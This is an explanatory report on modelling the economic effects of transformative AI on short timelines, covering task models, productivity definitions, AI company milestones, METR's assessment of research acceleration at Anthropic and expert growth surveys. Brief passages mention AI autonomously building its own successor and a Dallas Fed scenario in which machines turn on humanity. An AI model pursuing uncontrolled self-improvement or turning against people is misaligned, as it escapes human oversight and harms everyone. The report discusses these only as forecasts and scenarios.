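# Modelling the economic effects of transformative AI on short timelines

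## What are short-timeline AI scenarios, and which economic ideas do they call for?

Transformative artificial intelligence is AI whose economic effects are at least comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. Several AI companies expect to build such systems within a few years, and a growing branch of economics studies what would then happen to output, wages and jobs. A short-timeline scenario assumes that transformative AI arrives within about ten years, often within five, and traces what would follow. Predictions of these effects so far differ widely.

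OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a progress report published in September 2026, sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, a system that could advance deep learning under human supervision. In the same month, Korinek, Jones and colleagues published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), which models an extreme case in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. US GDP would then be growing at 15.4 percent a year, against 2 percent without AI. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), from that spring, estimated a far smaller effect, with output about 4 percent higher by 2040, according to the essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). That is just under 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year over fourteen years.

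Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how capable machines lead to a larger economy. It is unlikely to come from ignorance of the other side's arguments, since Charles Jones of Stanford co-wrote both papers. It also isn't a simple disagreement between predictions, because Korinek and colleagues, whose paper the AI company Anthropic published through its Anthropic Institute, attach no probability to their scenarios.

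### What counts as transformative

The term "transformative AI" goes back to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves a lot to judgment, he added more concrete conditions, any one of which is enough. One is AI that can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs worldwide in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of human workers. Another is AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing some technology that then drives the transition. A third is AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that transforms society directly.

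People kept taking "transformative AI" to mean a smaller change than intended. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser blamed fashionable talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much milder. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and on those measures the original Industrial Revolution was a far larger change than the Black Death or the two world wars.

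Economists wanted a definition of transformative AI that they could measure with the national accounts. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) tied the term to total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports their threshold as TFP growth of at least three to five times the historical average. American TFP has grown by about 1 percent a year since the Second World War, so the threshold is roughly 3 to 5 percent a year.

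Whether a scenario counts as transformative depends on the definition. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, TFP is growing at 7.3 percent a year by 2030, well above the threshold. In their middle, "substantial" scenario, TFP growth reaches only 2.3 percent and falls short, although GDP growth of 5.4 percent would beat the best year of the dot-com boom. A 2024 draft of Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's research agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, mentions that some observers use a much stricter test of 30 percent annual output growth. Even the extreme scenario reaches only about half that rate. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, use a looser definition, under which AI is transformative if it breaks either the steady growth of output per person or the stability of labour's share of income. The substantial scenario probably meets that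 definition.

Statisticians could check within a few years whether AI had met the productivity definition, whereas historians might take decades to settle whether it had met Karnofsky's broader one. But the productivity definition misses changes that GDP doesn't record. For example, AI could make possible a surveillance state that transformed society without changing TFP.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that AGI describes the technology while transformative AI describes the outcome, so either could exist without the other. For example, an AI that excelled only at chemistry might transform the economy through new materials, and an AGI that few firms adopted might barely affect GDP.

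A milestone, such as OpenAI's automated researcher, is a stated technical capability with a projected date, so it also belongs on the technology side. OpenAI set an earlier milestone, an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and met it by its own measurements. Meeting that milestone does not show whether the economy grew as a result.

### Ability, use and effect

Korinek and colleagues use separate numbers for what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, and how that use will affect output, wages and jobs. Public debate tends to conflate these three questions, and separating them makes it easier to see where two people disagree.

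Their capability number is the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, which they put at 14 percent in mid-2026. Diffusion is the share of individual instances of those tasks, such as a particular contract review or patient history, that people do with AI. They put it at 10 percent. Multiplying the two gives 1.4 percent of the economy's work. A third number measures how much more productive AI makes that work, and the product of all three determines the rise in TFP.

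The share of work that AI affects is the share of tasks it can affect multiplied by its rate of diffusion, so a very capable AI with few users has little effect. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect 50 percent of tasks by 2030 and diffusion reaches 60 percent, so AI affects 30 percent of all work. If diffusion reached only 20 percent, as in the modest scenario, AI with the same capability would affect 10 percent of work. That is less than the 12 percent in the substantial scenario, where AI can affect far fewer tasks but more people use it.

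The spread of AI is easy to overestimate. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, but a firm in that group may use it only occasionally and for few tasks. New technologies have often spread slowly, which is one reason economists who see AI as another general-purpose technology, like electricity, expect moderate effects.

The model separates AI's ability from its use more cleanly than the data do. The 14 percent starting figure for ability comes from tasks for which people already make significant use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A task that AI could do well but that hardly anyone uses it for counts as zero, so the figure partly measures use and probably understates ability.

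The effects on wages also differ by occupation. Economists measure these effects against the path the economy would have taken without AI. In the extreme scenario, the average wage in 2030 is 9.7 percent above that path. Wages in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) are 11.5 percent below it, and wages in all other occupations are 34 percent above it.

### Growth rates and levels

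Growth compounds, and small differences in the rate become large ones in the result. To estimate how many years an economy needs to double, divide 70 by its growth rate in percent. (The exact formula is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the growth rate as a decimal.)

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 18 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 | 1.4 |
| 4.7 percent | 15 | 2.3 |
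| 15 percent | 5 | 12.4 |

Korinek and colleagues expect the US economy to grow by roughly 2 percent a year without AI. It grew by 4.7 percent in 1999, the fastest year of the dot-com boom. At 15 percent a year, an economy would be about twelve times as large after 18 years.

A level, unlike a growth rate, measures how large the economy is at some date compared with where it would otherwise have been. *Understanding AI and Productivity*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, gives an ordinary example. If productivity grows by 2.2 percent a year instead of 1.5, GDP per person is 7 percent higher after a decade. Writers on AI quote growth rates and levels more or less interchangeably, which causes a lot of confusion. The 4 percent from Jones and Tonetti is a level in 2040, while the 15.4 percent from Korinek and colleagues is the growth rate over a single year.

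In the extreme scenario, GDP at the start of 2030 is 32 percent above the no-AI path. If growth were 15.4 percent a year from mid-2026, the gap would be nearly 60 percent, so the acceleration must come late. Korinek and colleagues find that almost all the divergence between their scenarios comes after 2027, so they would be hard to tell apart using early data.

Strictly, "explosive growth" means growth whose rate keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. An economy that grew at a constant 15 percent a year would not qualify. Many writers use the phrase more loosely, for any growth far above historical rates.

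### Productivity, labour's share and weak links

The most familiar productivity measure is output per hour of work, which rises when firms find better methods but also when they buy more machines. RAND, the American research institute, describes total factor productivity (TFP) as the residual, the growth left over after counting extra hours and extra capital. The distinction matters for AI because building data centres adds a great deal of capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP ends up 32 percent above its no-AI path, but TFP ends up only 13 percent above. A capital stock 56 percent larger accounts for much of the difference.

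The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive, about 60 percent in the United States. In the extreme scenario it falls to 45 percent, but total labour income stays almost exactly where it would have been because GDP is about a third larger (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). The extra income goes to the owners of capital.

Most of the models in this field are task models. Output comes from many tasks, and firms assign each task to people or machines, whichever costs less. Automation moves tasks from people to machines. In slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti illustrate this with farming, which went from people with hoes to horses with ploughs, then to tractors, and then to GPS-steered tractors. On this view, AI is the latest step in a long history of automation.

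How much each step adds depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, so a factory that makes a hundred times as many left shoes but no more right ones sells no more pairs. Butter and margarine have a very high elasticity because one can easily replace the other.

A small example shows how much hangs on this. Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, and AI multiplies the output of one of them by x while the other stays put. Total output, relative to where it started, is then

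Y = [½·x^((σ−1)/σ) + ½]^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of x, and at σ = 0 output doesn't move.)

| Output of the AI task | σ = 0 (shoes) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| without limit | 1 | 2 | no limit | no limit |

The elasticity of substitution between the two tasks hardly matters when machines become twice as productive, but it matters enormously when they become a hundred times as productive. With an elasticity of 0.5, a machine that did its half of the work infinitely well would only double total output. Moving all the freed workers to the other task would double output again. Output would then stop rising, because it would be limited by the task that machines can't yet do well, which economists call a weak link.

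Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. This value comes from an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and other estimates range from below one to above one, so much depends on an uncertain number. Even with weak links in the model, growth reaches 15 percent in their extreme case because they assume AI spreads very fast through a large part of cognitive work. This result does not require tasks to be easy substitutes for each other.

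Weak links can also disappear. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, explains that before industrialisation land was scarce and labour was cheap. Once machines multiplied, labour became the bottleneck, wages rose, and living standards in advanced economies grew about twentyfold. If AI and robots could eventually do all human work, firms could add labour by building more machines, and labour would no longer be a bottleneck. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accepts that automating the weak links would accelerate growth, but argues that the large gains will be delayed because the vast majority of weak links must be automated first. He gives the example of computers, which invert matrices very quickly but still need people to decide which matrix to invert.

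### How economists came to the subject

Economists discussed much of this before the current wave of AI. In September 2017, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) held a conference that led to the 2019 volume *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. One chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019), examines why measured productivity growth was slow despite astonishing new technologies. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz wrote a chapter on income distribution and unemployment. But the book dealt mainly with narrow AI, systems that excel at specific tasks.

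The sequel, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026), contains sixteen studies and grew out of a conference at Stanford in September 2025. According to its introduction, the organisers this time asked participants to suspend disbelief and assume that transformative AI already existed. One description they offered of such AI was Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center": millions of systems at or beyond the level of the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times as fast.

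The organisers asked all contributors to assume that transformative AI is close, but the contributors reached different conclusions. Benjamin Jones argues in his chapter that even unlimited machine intelligence would have to wait for physical experiments, regulators and human adopters. Pascual Restrepo derives a long run in which labour's share of income approaches zero even though people keep some economic role. Because both started from the organisers' assumption, neither result is evidence that it is true.

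By July 2026, many people outside that group also wanted to prepare. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which warns that AI could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. Korinek helped organise it, and Daron Acemoglu signed it, although his own published estimate of AI's effect on output is slightly below even the modest scenario.

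## What have AI companies projected, and how far can economists rely on them?

Most of the dates used in short-timeline scenarios come from a few people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Economists who want to model one of these forecasts need its exact wording, because two people can name the same year but mean systems with quite different capabilities.

### The dated milestones

On a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman described plans for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took the 2028 goal to mean AI that handles entire research projects by itself. The Information reported a vaguer goal from chief scientist Jakub Pachocki of systems that can do more advanced AI research by March 2028. When OpenAI restated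 the target in September 2026, it described a researcher working under human supervision. According to Fortune (2026), that system could set its own research questions. The 2028 date has not changed, but the accounts differ on how much humans would be involved.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further in *Automating AI Research* (2026), putting the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* adds a figure of 30 percent by 2027 and traces Clark's case mainly to benchmark trends. Clark's test is a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", so a system could meet it without being allowed to try. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) paraphrased this as a model fully training its successor, which is a stronger claim.

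Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that his "country of geniuses" could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In January 2026 he thought it could be as little as one or two years away. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has been more cautious. In March 2025 he expected it to take five to ten years to reach AGI, by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities people have.

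Forecasts differ partly because forecasters use different definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. Both estimates were made before most of the recent progress and look late now, but the 69-year gap shows how much later people expect machines to be fully adopted than to be capable of the work.

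### Claims about growth

Some insiders also predict growth rates. Amodei has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, suggested 30 percent or more in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*.

These economic claims deserve less deference than the technical ones. The head of an AI company may well know better than any economist what next year's model will do, but that knowledge doesn't help much in predicting how fast hospitals will adopt it or which tasks will hold back the rest of the economy. So an economist can accept OpenAI's date for an automated researcher and still reject Amodei's growth rate. Korinek and colleagues do reach 15.4 percent in their extreme scenario, but they derive it from stated assumptions about tasks and diffusion that a reader can change.

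### AI 2027 and its moving dates

The best-known scenario from outside the companies is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, a fictional company automates coding in early 2027, uses that to automate AI research, and has superintelligent AI by the end of the year. Kokotajlo's own median forecast was already 2028 when the scenario came out, and by November 2025 he was saying "around 2030".

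A year later the evidence pointed the other way. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) judged progress to be several months ahead of the scenario. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that a naive reading of the newest data implies much shorter timelines than the *AI 2027* team had projected. Both were reacting to a study of Anthropic by METR, the AI evaluation nonprofit where Cotra works.

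### Evidence from inside the companies

OpenAI's research intern is the only firm milestone above whose date has passed. OpenAI says it reached the goal on time. It defines an intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Much of the published support concerns usage. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in the research organisation. Before June, their total running time had been less than the human staff's working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI also reported rising success rates, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

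Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI alone chose the target, decided what would count as reaching it and judged the result. OpenAI probably met the milestone as worded, but the wording is generous because "can carry out" sets no success rate and human direction allows for a lot of help.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is stronger evidence because outsiders measured the acceleration. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they would not have been surprised by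 a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

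METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to build a model) did not explain it. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up within the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. That leaves a sizeable gap between METR's findings and Clark's prediction for 2028.

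Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic relied on expected progress under the second condition. It based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models.

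A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold and did not seem close to replacing its research staff. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, and that Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The announcement therefore adds little to METR's measurements as evidence for short timelines, and it is itself a forecast by the company whose forecasts are in question.

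There are still good reasons to give expectations some weight. An acceleration shows up in benchmarks only after the research behind it has finished, and Anthropic admitted in the same series of filings that it had failed to notice a past acceleration until afterwards.

### Paid work outside the laboratory

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on work that is closer to ordinary economic activity. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to do, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional about 11.5 hours. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

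In October 2025, the best agent's work passed on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score therefore rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months. People had paid for the work in these projects, so it is hard to argue that recent progress is confined to coding and tests with clear-cut answers.

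A score of 41.3 percent on the index doesn't show that AI can now do 41 percent of remote work, because the projects are self-contained, with a fixed brief and files to hand over, while many jobs consist largely of finding out what a client or colleague wants. A client also can't tell in advance which 59 percent of projects will fail, so someone has to check everything. And the index measures ability rather than use, so a model could get this score even if hardly any firms used it for such projects.

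### Interests, secrecy and track records

AI companies profit if people believe their projections. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's share filing as a business plan built around automating AI research. He reports that the company has raised $141 billion and committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. A company with commitments that large needs investors to expect a great deal from AI.

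The bias isn't always towards hype, though. A company that has promised extra safeguards once it crosses a threshold has some reason to report the crossing late. In its August risk report, Anthropic described the acceleration as less than a factor of 2. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold in July, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unpublished version, but thought the public version understated the acceleration.

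Secrecy is harder to get around, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points, including how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR took no payment from Anthropic and has criticised it before. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. But one member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticised redactions.

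Past forecasts have a mixed record. In 2024 Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025. In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, but the software industry was nowhere near that by September. OpenAI met its target date for the research intern, under a definition it had written itself. Sceptics have been wrong too. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

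These cases are too few, and too skewed toward the ones people remember, to yield a hit rate. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. At most, the cases suggest that the companies have been better at predicting what AI would learn to do than when it would do so.

AI researchers' views differ partly by employer. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs, and were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI capabilities.

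Interviewees gave several explanations for the disagreement between the two groups. Company researchers said they had watched up close as earlier objections failed one after another. Academics said decades of broken promises had created a culture of criticism among them, and one PhD student said anyone who raises such ideas risks being taken for a crackpot. Sceptics said companies have an incentive to over-promise because they answer to investors, and several interviewees noted that people who already believe tend to join the companies.

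Because of those selection effects, agreement among company researchers is weaker evidence than their number suggests. But the academics' doubts are also partly habit, and the interviews took place before the acceleration that METR measured. Only 25 of the 182 researchers that Field and colleagues invited took part, so the interviews are better evidence of the reasons on each side than of how common each view is.

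### From a milestone to a model input

An economist who wants to model the effects of OpenAI's automated AI researcher needs to know which tasks it would do, how reliably and at what cost, from what date, and how widely people would use it. The table compares OpenAI's target with Clark's forecast and with the staff-replacement test in Anthropic's policy.

| Model input | Automated AI researcher | AI research without people | Replacing Anthropic's research staff |
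|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Advancing deep learning and alignment, under human supervision | Everything needed to build a successor | Everything its research scientists and engineers do |
| Cost | Not stated | Not stated | Within a factor of 5 of competitive |
| Reliability | Not stated | Enough that success is plausible | Enough to substitute fully |
| Date | March 2028 | End of 2028 | None |
| Probability | Not stated | 60 percent or more | None |
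| Extent of use | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The tasks matter most. If AI does a share s of research work k times as fast and people do the rest at their old pace, research as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does 80 percent of the work (s) 10 times as fast as people (k), research goes 3.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would only raise that to 5 times. If AI did 95 percent of the work, research would go 6.9 times as fast with k at 10, and 20 times as fast with an infinitely fast AI. The speedup therefore depends heavily on how much work is left under "human supervision", and OpenAI hasn't said how much that is. People there still set priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents produce. Fifteen of the people Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished having good research ideas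 from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate.

Cost determines whether AI takes over a task. An AI that cost four times as much as Anthropic's staff would pass the company's test, but in a task model it would get none of the work, though a company in a race might pay the premium for speed. The median OpenAI researcher already uses more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth use over $7,000. Those sums may make sense next to an AI researcher's salary, but most American workers earn well under $600 a day, so the same system could be far too expensive in an ordinary office. Poor reliability adds to the cost because people have to spend time intervening.

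The companies' published figures don't translate directly into a speed-up either. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming the code was as good and concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him.

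Cotra works backwards from METR's doubling and arrives at a much larger number. An example in Anthropic's policy helps to show the logic. Suppose training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so that together they give a ninefold gain. Two years' progress in one is then an 81-fold gain. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' worth (3 × 3 × 3). Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace is proportional to

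√(labour × experimental compute)

and tripling it with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9. She raises it to about 10 for today, very tentatively, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster.

Informal estimates from Anthropic's staff, at around 12, are close to hers. Such estimates are shaky. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers both how much time they saved with AI and how much more value they created, because the two can differ. Someone who uses AI to build a dashboard in minutes instead of days appears to have saved days of work, but might never have built it without AI. For now, a modeller could defend a researcher speed-up of either 2 or 10 for the same company in the same year.

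The last inputs are the date and the extent of use. AI research is a tiny part of the economy. If 10,000 researchers each did work worth $1 million a year, their work would be worth $10 billion, or about 0.03 percent of a $30 trillion GDP. Automating all of it would therefore have little direct effect on GDP. Any large effect has to come from the rest of the economy using better AI, or from the same system doing other people's jobs.

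How soon automated AI researchers spread through the economy depends on whether the company that builds them releases them. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. Many thought scarce computing power would be more valuable to a company for internal use than for serving customers. An economist who assumes that automated researchers start to spread in March 2028 is therefore also assuming that OpenAI will have released them by then, but OpenAI has given no release date.

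## Should the milestones be modelled as conditional scenarios or folded into one forecast?

An economist who has turned a company's milestone into model inputs still has to decide how to handle the chance that it will arrive late or never. They can fold that doubt into a single growth forecast, or set it aside and work out what would happen if the milestone were met. The choice matters because published estimates differ so widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives a range of 0.1 to 30 percent of extra growth a year over the next decade, and the average of those two figures is about 15 percent, which neither side expects.

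A milestone as uncertain as an automated AI researcher by 2028 is usually best modelled as a scenario first, with its probability added afterwards as a separate number that readers can replace with their own. A single forecast has its uses, but it combines the milestone's probability with its economic effects, so readers can't see how much each contributes to the result.

### Three procedures

An unconditional forecast combines every course AI might take, weighted by probability, into one figure. A treasury needs a figure like this to project next year's tax revenue, and anyone can check later whether it was right. But a forecast of 2.5 percent growth could come from someone who is nearly sure of 2.5 percent or from someone who thinks 2 percent is most likely but sees a small chance of an enormous boom, and those two people should prepare for different things.

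A scenario without a probability describes only what would happen if its assumptions held. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, June 2025) sketches four paths for American GDP per person to 2050. The first continues the trend since 1870 of 1.9 percent growth a year. The second adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade, which leaves GDP per person a few thousand dollars higher in 2050. In the third, a "benign" singularity, machines learn to produce everything and income rises steeply. In the fourth, machines turn on humanity and GDP falls to zero. Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for putting much weight on either extreme, but gave no probabilities.

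*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2025), compares two stylised futures. In Tool World, AI only helps human workers and researchers. In Agent World, AI systems can do the work themselves, and firms add more of them by buying computing power. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain inputs from wide ranges each time. Growth averaged 2.0 percent a year in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World, where GDP ended up on average 3.55 times as large.

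The spread of results across the 1,000 runs depends on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so it doesn't give reliable probabilities. He labels some of the ranges "pure speculation", including the one for the year in which AI could begin to replicate itself. He also assumes that Agent World's AI is safe, and says that neither world is a prediction. The comparison is still useful because it estimates how much growth a society would lose by being cautious and keeping to Tool World until 2045. Other benefits, such as greater safety, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times today's annual GDP to make up for that loss.

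At the Threshold 2030 conference in Boston in October 2024, thirty economists, AI policy experts and forecasters considered three levels of AI ability in 2030, from improved chatbots to systems that beat people at all cognitive work. The organisers asked them to set their own expectations aside, and the futures they wrote for the highest level included unemployment of 40 percent. When the same participants forecast 2030 from their own beliefs, they expected only a moderate rise in global unemployment and a stable labour share. Someone who thought the highest level unlikely could consistently hold both views.

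Economists can combine the scenarios into one forecast by giving each a probability and taking the weighted average. The scenarios must then cover every possibility without overlapping, so that their probabilities add up to 100 percent. This takes more work, but it lets economists update the forecast when AI progress speeds up and see whether two forecasters disagree about AI progress or about its economic effects.

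### A survey that used all three scenarios and their probabilities

The most detailed example is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed four groups between October 2025 and the end of February 2026: 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions) and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average and also asked about six policies.

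Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted finished the survey. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less cited than those invited, and only two came from the pool of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. Reweighting the answers by experience and region changed the results little.

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030:

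- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, outperforms all freelance programmers and paralegals, and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Robots can help in any home or factory.

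AI counted as able to do something only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The instructions also said that the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting it into a business could delay its use. So a respondent could accept the rapid scenario in full and still forecast ordinary growth. Slow adoption does seem to have been part of the economists' reasoning. Even with rapid progress, their median forecast was that generative AI would assist 24 percent of American work hours in 2030.

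The rapid scenario doesn't correspond to any company's milestone. OpenAI could build its automated researcher without any progress in robotics, whereas the rapid scenario includes robots that work in any factory. The probability economists gave to the rapid scenario is therefore not their probability that OpenAI will meet its target.

### What the respondents forecast

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The other groups' averages were similar. The table shows each group's average probability for the rapid scenario and its median forecasts of annual GDP growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049.

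| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth, all things considered | Growth if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14 percent | 2.5, then 2.5 percent | 3.3, then 3.5 percent |
| AI experts | 16 percent | 2.5, then 3.0 percent | 3.7, then 5.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 13 percent | 2.5, then 2.5 percent | 3.7, then 4.0 percent |
| General public | 18 percent | 2.4, then 2.8 percent | 3.5, then 4.5 percent |

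The economists' 2.5 percent is slightly more optimistic than most government and private forecasts. Karger and colleagues compared it with nine such forecasts for 2025–2029, and eight were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent.

Growth of 3.5 percent would be high but not unprecedented. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, the United States last had a decade of faster growth in 1992–2001. If growth rose gradually to 3.5 percent, the economy in 2050 would be 25 percent larger than in the economists' unconditional forecast. Economists also expect TFP to be growing by 2.5 percent a year by 2050 if progress is rapid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues require 3 to 5 percent for AI to count as transformative, so by their definition the median economist doesn't expect transformative AI even if AI surpasses people at most tasks.

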